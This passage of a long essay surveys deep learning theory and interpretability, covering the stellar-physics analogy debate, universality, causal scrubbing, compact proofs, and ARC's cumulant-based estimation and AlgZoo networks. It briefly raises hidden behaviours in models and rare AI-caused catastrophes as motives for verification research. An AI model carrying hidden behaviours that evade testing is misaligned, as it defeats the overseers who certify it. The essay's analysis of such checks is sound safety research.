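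None of this explains the sun. Physicists reached the standard model of particle physics by improving the same kinds of tools, though a critic might have concluded that physics was on the wrong track. Vaintrob suggests that sparse autoencoders, infinitely wide networks and toy tasks such as modular addition could similarly develop into reliable ways of finding mechanisms. Until researchers have most of the relevant pieces, they should expect to explain only a tiny fraction of what they observe.

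LawrenceC answered that physicists of that time knew much more about the sun than this suggests, and compared their knowledge with the state of deep learning theory.

| Known about the sun by the mid-1930s | Counterpart in deep learning, according to LawrenceC |
|---|---|
| It consists mainly of hydrogen and helium | only very rudimentary |
| Its energy comes from turning hydrogen into helium | only very rudimentary |
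| Mass, brightness and temperature are related across stars | scaling laws |
| White dwarfs and neutron stars are possible remnants of stars | perhaps the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits |
| Stars change over very long times | how well deep learning works in practice |

The second row shows how much a coarse theory can achieve once it includes the right mechanism. By 1920, Francis Aston had built an instrument precise enough to show that four hydrogen nuclei have about 0.7% more mass than one helium nucleus. Arthur Eddington argued that this missing mass was the source of the sun's energy, although he did not know how the nuclei fused. If the sun were all hydrogen, E = mc² implies that it could shine at its present rate for about 100 billion years. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin, who knew nothing of nuclear energy, had estimated the sun's age at about 20 million years, which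 was far too little time to account for the fossil record.

LawrenceC considers Kelvin the closer parallel to classical learning theory. More work within classical physics could not have corrected Kelvin's estimate, because an essential mechanism was missing. LawrenceC says the world should invest much more in theory, but finds the ambitions of learning mechanics so reduced "as to be uninteresting". In LawrenceC's view, a theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a new insight comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, or produce striking experimental results. LawrenceC credits singular learning theory with several such insights.

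LawrenceC also gave an argument for the other side. Physicists eventually needed a theory of the weak nuclear force to calculate how fast hydrogen fuses, and the standard model to explain why the sun seemed to produce too few neutrinos, although in 1935 further work on pure quantum theory might have seemed irrelevant to the sun's future. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections but replied that mean-field theory does contain a new insight. Calculations with the neural tangent kernel always start from a trivial solution and add corrections to it, whereas mean-field calculations can start from non-trivial solutions that behave better. The mean-field derivation of waves for modular addition partly supports this reply.

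LawrenceC is right about the history, but Vaintrob's point about method does not depend on it, because tools that explain little today may still be the right ones to develop. A more important difference between stars and networks is that a star's mass and initial composition largely determine how it will develop, so a general theory of stars applies to the sun once astronomers have measured a few numbers. Nobody knows a similarly short list of measurements that would let researchers work out what a trained network computes.

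### The argument from universality

The programme's defenders expect simple descriptions because different networks often behave alike. A behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what they have in common, so it can be described more simply than any one of them. Kunin told Imbue that without such shared behaviour, every model would need its own theory.

Simon and colleagues cite evidence from diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. Three models with different architectures produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. This agreement on individual outputs goes well beyond a shared scaling exponent.

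The argument gives a good reason to look for simple laws of shared behaviour. But a law that is the same for every model cannot explain how two models differ. The five modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues all used waves, but at different frequencies, which the law covering all five leaves out. For someone choosing among McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, the differences on altered sentences may matter more than what the copies share.

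The commenter who wrote about signal processing drew this distinction with examples from physics. Almost any substance can behave like a gas, but fatigue and fracture strength can depend on the details of a particular sample. Simon compares μP to the rules that let engineers learn about a large bridge from a small model. Such rules help engineers choose a design, but they have to inspect a finished bridge to find a crack in it.

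However, a universal law need not be coarse. Newton's law of gravitation is the same for Mars and Jupiter, but it predicts different orbits for them because it takes their positions and velocities as inputs. Similarly, the theory of belief states applies one rule, optimal prediction, to every source of data and predicts a different geometry for each. A universal theory can therefore account for differences between models if it takes the relevant differences in data and training as inputs.

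Gradient descent meets this condition, but running it does not explain the network's computation. A useful theory needs a description of the data that is much shorter than the data but still determines that computation, and nobody has such a description for English.

The three diffusion models computed nearly the same function, but they may have used different steps. If models also share circuits, researchers can carry an explanation from one model to another. The 2021 note on biology reports that the same features and circuits do recur across models. It describes the recurrence of a circuit as more specific than the usual cases of convergent evolution, and closer to the same mutation arising twice independently. This kind of universality would help interpretability directly, without researchers first needing a law about aggregates.

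How far models converge is unsettled. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder, objected in the interview that a model trained only on red images and one trained only on blue images could not end up the same. Simon replied that rich enough datasets might still reveal the same underlying world, and pointed to similarities between image and text models. Kunin warned that very different objects can look alike in high dimensions, so researchers may be fooling themselves. Researchers disagree about how to correct measures of similarity, which shows that the warning is justified.

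### Disagreements about facts and about the word "theory"

One factual dispute is whether lessons from simple tasks will carry over to tasks whose structure nobody knows. Kunin studies algebraic problems because the right features are known there, and hopes that an understanding of how networks acquire them will transfer. Kunin suggests that the outcome could be an alternative algorithm rather than a prediction in the usual sense. Run on the same data, this algorithm would reach the same solution as training, but in steps that people can interpret. Albrecht imagines moving from modular addition to long addition with carrying, and then to richer tasks until the data resemble ordinary text. Success with text would greatly weaken the objection that the programme cannot recover particular algorithms, while failure to get past algebra would strengthen it.

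The dispute over whether success would deserve the name "a scientific theory of deep learning" is about how to use the word "theory", so no experiment can settle it. Both sides agree that learning mechanics on its own would not reveal what a particular model's computation means. Simon and colleagues regard this as a normal division of labour among physics, biology and psychology. The name is reasonable by the standard of thermodynamics, which is a theory of heat even though it does not track individual molecules. LawrenceC expects a theory of deep learning to cover what networks learn as well as how training proceeds.

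The name can still mislead people about what to expect from the theory. In the interview, Kunin and Albrecht both compared the theory they want to civil engineering, which lets engineers know when a bridge might fall. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among their goals. A regulator who heard that deep learning now had a scientific theory might assume that developers could use it to certify a model. But a theory of aggregate statistics, however accurate, could not rule out a hidden behaviour in a particular model.

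## Tests that would show progress beyond current theory

Both sides of this dispute could accept some results as progress towards explaining particular networks. Useful tests concern the variables and steps inside one network, or behaviour that its average loss does not reveal. Every such test can be passed without explaining the network, so its design matters almost as much as the score.

### Predicting a network before training

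In one test, theorists would use a network's data, architecture and training settings to predict the algorithm it will learn, or its answers to some unusual inputs. Someone would then train the network to check the prediction. Consistent success would show that the theorists understand why training produces one algorithm rather than another.

The best results so far concern networks trained on artificial data. Shai and colleagues predicted a fractal in a transformer's activations, and several theories predict waves in networks trained to add. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a scaling exponent from real text, but the exponent is a coarse quantity. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a language model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, but they derived this from a circuit in the trained model.

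A harder test would be to predict differences between networks with nearly equal loss. For McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, this would mean using a theory to forecast each copy's accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped, given its starting weights and the order of its training examples, which nobody has done.

Forecasts also need to be specific. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues used five of 56 possible frequencies, and there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five. A forecast that the network will use waves rules out none of them. The theories of Kunin and of Tian imply that, in simpler networks, the random initial weights decide which frequencies appear. A theorist who knew the initial weights could therefore try to predict the exact set.

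A forecaster could pass without any theory by training many similar networks and reporting the most common outcome. If 70% of networks of some width learn the Pizza algorithm, a forecaster who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time. Training an exact copy of the network would give a perfect forecast. The test should therefore use tasks or architectures that nobody has surveyed, and the forecast should take much less compute than the training run.

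### Defining features and circuits

Interpretability researchers usually assume that features and circuits are linear, sparse and local. A mathematical theory of features and circuits would let them predict when this assumption holds and whether a sparse autoencoder could work on a given layer.

Only parts of a theory of features exist so far. The arithmetic of superposition shows how sparse features must be to share a layer, and the theory of belief states predicts that a linear map can recover beliefs from activations. The network trained on addition modulo 113 represents a number as an angle on a circle, which takes two directions per frequency, so defining a feature as a single direction is too narrow. No theory yet predicts which of these arrangements a network will use on natural data.

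A definition can also be so flexible that everything satisfies it. The best-developed formal candidate, causal abstraction, matches each variable in a proposed algorithm to part of a network's activations. The match is good if changing the variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations have the same effect on the output. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that if the matching can use arbitrarily complicated functions, almost any network matches any algorithm. They obtained perfect scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

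Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear matches, but then they assume linearity instead of explaining when it holds. A satisfactory definition would need an independent justification for its restrictions, for example one based on how networks learn.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing

An explanation is faithful if it describes steps that the network uses. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers disable the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour persists. In mean ablation, they fix each of those parts at its average activation. Averaging over all kinds of text is a stricter test than averaging over the prompts for one task, because the single-task average still contains whatever those prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues used the stricter version for their sparse transformers.

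Mean ablation leaves the parts inside the circuit untouched, so it does not check what the explanation says about them. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, introduced a test in 2022 that does. It is called causal scrubbing, and it has four steps:

1. State which variable each part of the circuit is supposed to represent.
2. For each part, choose another input at random on which that variable has the same value.
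3. Replace the part's activation with its activation on that other input. Parts that are supposedly irrelevant receive activations from any random input.
4. Measure how well the altered network performs.

The neuron's activation is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. If the model uses the neuron only for the type of mark, its activation can be swapped between any two texts with double marks without damaging the model's predictions. If the model also uses the neuron to judge how long ago the string began, the swap will damage them.

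Researchers often report the share of the loss that the altered network recovers:

(L_base − L_altered) / (L_base − L_original),

where L_base is the loss of a crude baseline. The choice of scale matters a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition had a loss of 2.94 with only the necessary pieces, against 2.71 for the original model. If the baseline's loss were 7, the recovered share would be 95%. Measured by the pretraining needed to reach the same loss, the same result was 11.8%.

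*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests. The two kinds of measure it mentions are causal scrubbing and replacing activations with ones simulated from the written descriptions of features. It does not link the zero to a particular experiment, so the claim is one researcher's summary of the field. The claim is plausible because errors compound. If each of 30 layers kept 90% of the relevant information after the replacement, only about 4% would be left at the end. A score of zero means the altered model does no better than the baseline, which can happen even if much of the explanation is true.

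Treating the whole network as the circuit gives a perfect score, because nothing needs replacing. Errors in two parts may also cancel out, and researchers can choose behaviours that happen to be simple. According to the essay, random neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. A convincing result would therefore report the explanation's size and cover randomly chosen parts of the model.

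### Compact proofs

Unlike ablation, which tests a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to shorten proofs of the models' accuracy. The transformers had one layer of attention and no feed-forward network, and their task was to output the largest of k numbers.

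With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on every one proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Understanding the network's method lets a proof check far fewer cases. Its attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The head adds up a separate contribution from each position, so the worst case for a given largest number and a given last number occurs when the other positions all hold the most misleading number. If the network is right in that case, it is right for every mixture of numbers in those positions. The proof then needs to consider only about 64³, or 262,144, combinations, with a few arrangements of each.

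Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy on 151 networks. On average, the networks were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and a proof shorter than checking every input guaranteed about 98%. Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, meaning ones closer to the true accuracy. A proof that is both short and tight is therefore evidence of understanding. Neither property is enough alone, since checking every input gives a perfectly tight guarantee and a very short proof can guarantee almost nothing.

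The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Real weights differ from the ideal pattern by many small, unstructured errors. These mostly cancel when the network runs, but a proof can only be kept short by assuming that they all push towards the wrong answer. The errors accumulate with depth, so nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

### Rival explanations of group multiplication

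Compact proofs have already helped with one dispute about how networks compute their answers. Several teams had trained small networks to combine the 120 rearrangements of five objects, which form the group S₅. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with each candidate answer. This method generalises the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that neurons instead sort the rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized blocks such as "all rearrangements that put the third object first". Both teams supported their accounts with evidence from inside the networks.

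Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn the accounts into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Neither account led to a useful guarantee that took less computation than checking all 14,400 pairs. They then found further structure in the weights that connects the matrices with the blocks. A proof based on this fuller account ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

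The proofs showed that both earlier accounts were incomplete, even though the evidence for each had looked good. They are less informative about the other 55% of the networks, because a weak guarantee could mean either that a network uses a different mechanism or only that the proof allows for too much noise.

### Estimating a network's average output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, uses estimates instead of proofs. An estimate can assume that small errors are unrelated and mostly cancel, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

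ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the interest in rare disasters. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply the estimates.

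ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but uses the term for one that follows from the structure of the network instead of assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only by the contribution of those 100 inputs to the average over all possible inputs, until there was a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

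As a small example of such an estimate, suppose a network computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables.

1. Each inner ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341.
2. Their difference z therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
3. If z were normally distributed, the mean of ReLU(z) would be √0.682 × 0.399, or 0.329.

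The true mean is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because z is not normally distributed. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. On this tiny network, sampling about 120 random inputs would typically give an equally accurate answer, and sampling more would typically give a better one. In a wide layer, z is a sum of many terms and much closer to normal, so the estimate is far more accurate.

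ARC's method, cumulant propagation, improves on step 3 by tracking more statistics. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second consists of the variances and covariances, and the third and later ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the previous layer.

### Results on random networks

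In 2025 ARC had algorithms that matched sampling on several problems with random components, and a proof sketch for random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed the proof for fully connected networks with polynomial activation functions in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

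The algorithm of Wu and colleagues estimates one network's average from its weights, whereas signal propagation theory averages over random weights. The algorithm therefore distinguishes between networks that the older theory treats as identical.

They tested it on ReLU networks of width 256. The advantage over sampling was largest in shallow networks. They conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At K = 3, doubling the depth could increase the error eightfold. ARC then launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to find better methods, and allowed contestants to use sampling.

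| Width | Hidden layers | Comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | cumulants better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 256 | 4 | cumulants better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 256 | 8 | cumulants worse at K = 4 |
| 256 | 32 (contest, first phase) | best entries mostly variants of sampling |
| 1,024 | 16 (contest, second phase) | cumulants better by a factor of about 200 |

The first-phase result comes from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, which also says that the organisers made the second-phase networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey on the contest's forum, describes an improved cumulant method that cut the error of the K = 3 version by 77%. On networks with 32 layers, the improved method's error was still 7.94 times that of a carefully spaced set of samples. The factor of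 200 is self-reported by the contestant 504aldo in *Everything we tried*.

The contest also shows that an estimator can succeed without much understanding. ARC's full method needed too much compute for the second phase, so 504aldo replaced most of the fourth cumulants with the covariances multiplied by one fitted number per layer. This roughly halved the error, but 504aldo does not know why it works. The fitted numbers came from eight random networks, and there is no evidence that they would suit a trained one.

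The method has done especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the average output became a small probability, then compared their algorithm with random sampling that used a similar amount of computation, about 5,700 samples. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the algorithm's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller.

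### Trained networks and AlgZoo

These guarantees apply only to random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need an additional explanation of which ones to track. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

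The additional explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes this loophole by requiring one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The explanation may be as long as the network's weights, and ARC expects that people may find it just as hard to read. An algorithm could therefore use the explanation to make successful estimates even if no person understood the network. An ARC researcher acknowledges in an overview of the group's work that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure.

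The difficulty of explaining a network's computation already appears in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For each number x, they update a vector of hidden neurons by h ← ReLU(Wh + vx).

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Explanation |
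|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | incomplete |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built network, v is (1, −1) and the rows of W are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). After reading a and then b, its two neurons hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). If b is larger, only the first neuron is active, and the output weights select the first position. The trained network does nearly the same, but in some regions it weights the two numbers unequally, by about 1 part in 2,048. ARC uses this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

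ARC also counts how many bits of surprising information an explanation uses. For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for checking signs and sizes, 4 for comparing coefficients, and about 22 for finding that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

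In the network with 432 parameters, ARC worked out the approximate role of five of the 16 hidden neurons. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number excluding the one at a particular position. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and small errors in the approximations add up. ARC has not been able to turn this partial account into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says doing so would be a major breakthrough.

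To rule out a lucky guess of a network's accuracy, such as 95.3%, ARC proposes adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the estimation method's error over many noisy versions. If the method did as well as sampling on this test, that would show that its account of the network tracks changes in the weights.

### Building a mechanism on purpose

Engineers often show they understand a device by building one. For neural networks, that could mean writing weights by hand or choosing training data that makes a specified mechanism form.

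Researchers can already write a network's weights for simple procedures instead of training them. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights. Because its users know the mechanism those weights implement, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

A hand-built network proves that a mechanism can do a task, but trained networks may do it differently. ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers, which is 99% accurate, has 22 hidden neurons that track maximums. The trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of these to neurons in its own design. Rebuilding part of a trained network is more informative, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced most of one network's neurons with simple formulas.

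Choosing training data to produce an intended mechanism is a better test of a theory of training, because gradient descent still has to produce the mechanism. The closest result is Wang and Murfet's experiment with bracket-checking algorithms, though they already knew the candidate algorithms. Someone could also pass this test by trying many datasets until one worked, so a stricter version would allow only one training run and have a second team, unaware of the intended mechanism, identify what the network had learned.

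### Networks without a short explanation

All these tests assume that networks have explanations much shorter than their weights, but some may not. Simon and colleagues want a theory that leaves out detail, and for those networks such a theory could miss most of what there is to explain.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network that memorised 50,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 images, each drawn from ten classes. Any explanation that accounts for all the labels must contain about 166,000 bits, because random labels cannot be compressed. That is only about 0.3% of the 53 million bits in the network's weights at ordinary precision. There might also be a short account of how the network stores and retrieves the labels, with the labels listed in an appendix. Language models probably contain both material that has to be listed and material that can be described briefly, because they store many unrelated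 facts but apply general procedures to them.

Besides being short, a useful explanation must let people answer questions about the network without repeating its training. The researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind network that learned to play games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training procedure and a random seed would reproduce AlphaZero's weights exactly. That program is far shorter than the network, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses a move.

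A network might also have many short explanations but no short overall one. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether each mechanistic explanation might hold only for a small region of the data. ARC met a version of this problem in AlgZoo. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each, and ARC could check the regions of the ten-parameter network one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network the list of regions would be longer than the list of weights.

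In the worst case, even a simple mechanism could be impossible to recover from a trained network's weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs, and weights might hide an algorithm in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks like this.

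Researchers could test the objection by training networks of increasing size on related tasks and recording, for each, the length of the shortest explanation they can find that passes a fixed test, such as a proof or an estimate that competes with sampling. If explanations grew much more slowly than the number of weights, the objection would be weaker. The ten-parameter network's 40 bits are an eighth of the 320 bits that store its weights, but ARC has no comparable figure for the 432-parameter network. If explanations grew as fast as the number of weights despite a long search for shorter ones, that would support the objection but not prove it, because no general procedure can establish that a shorter description does not exist.
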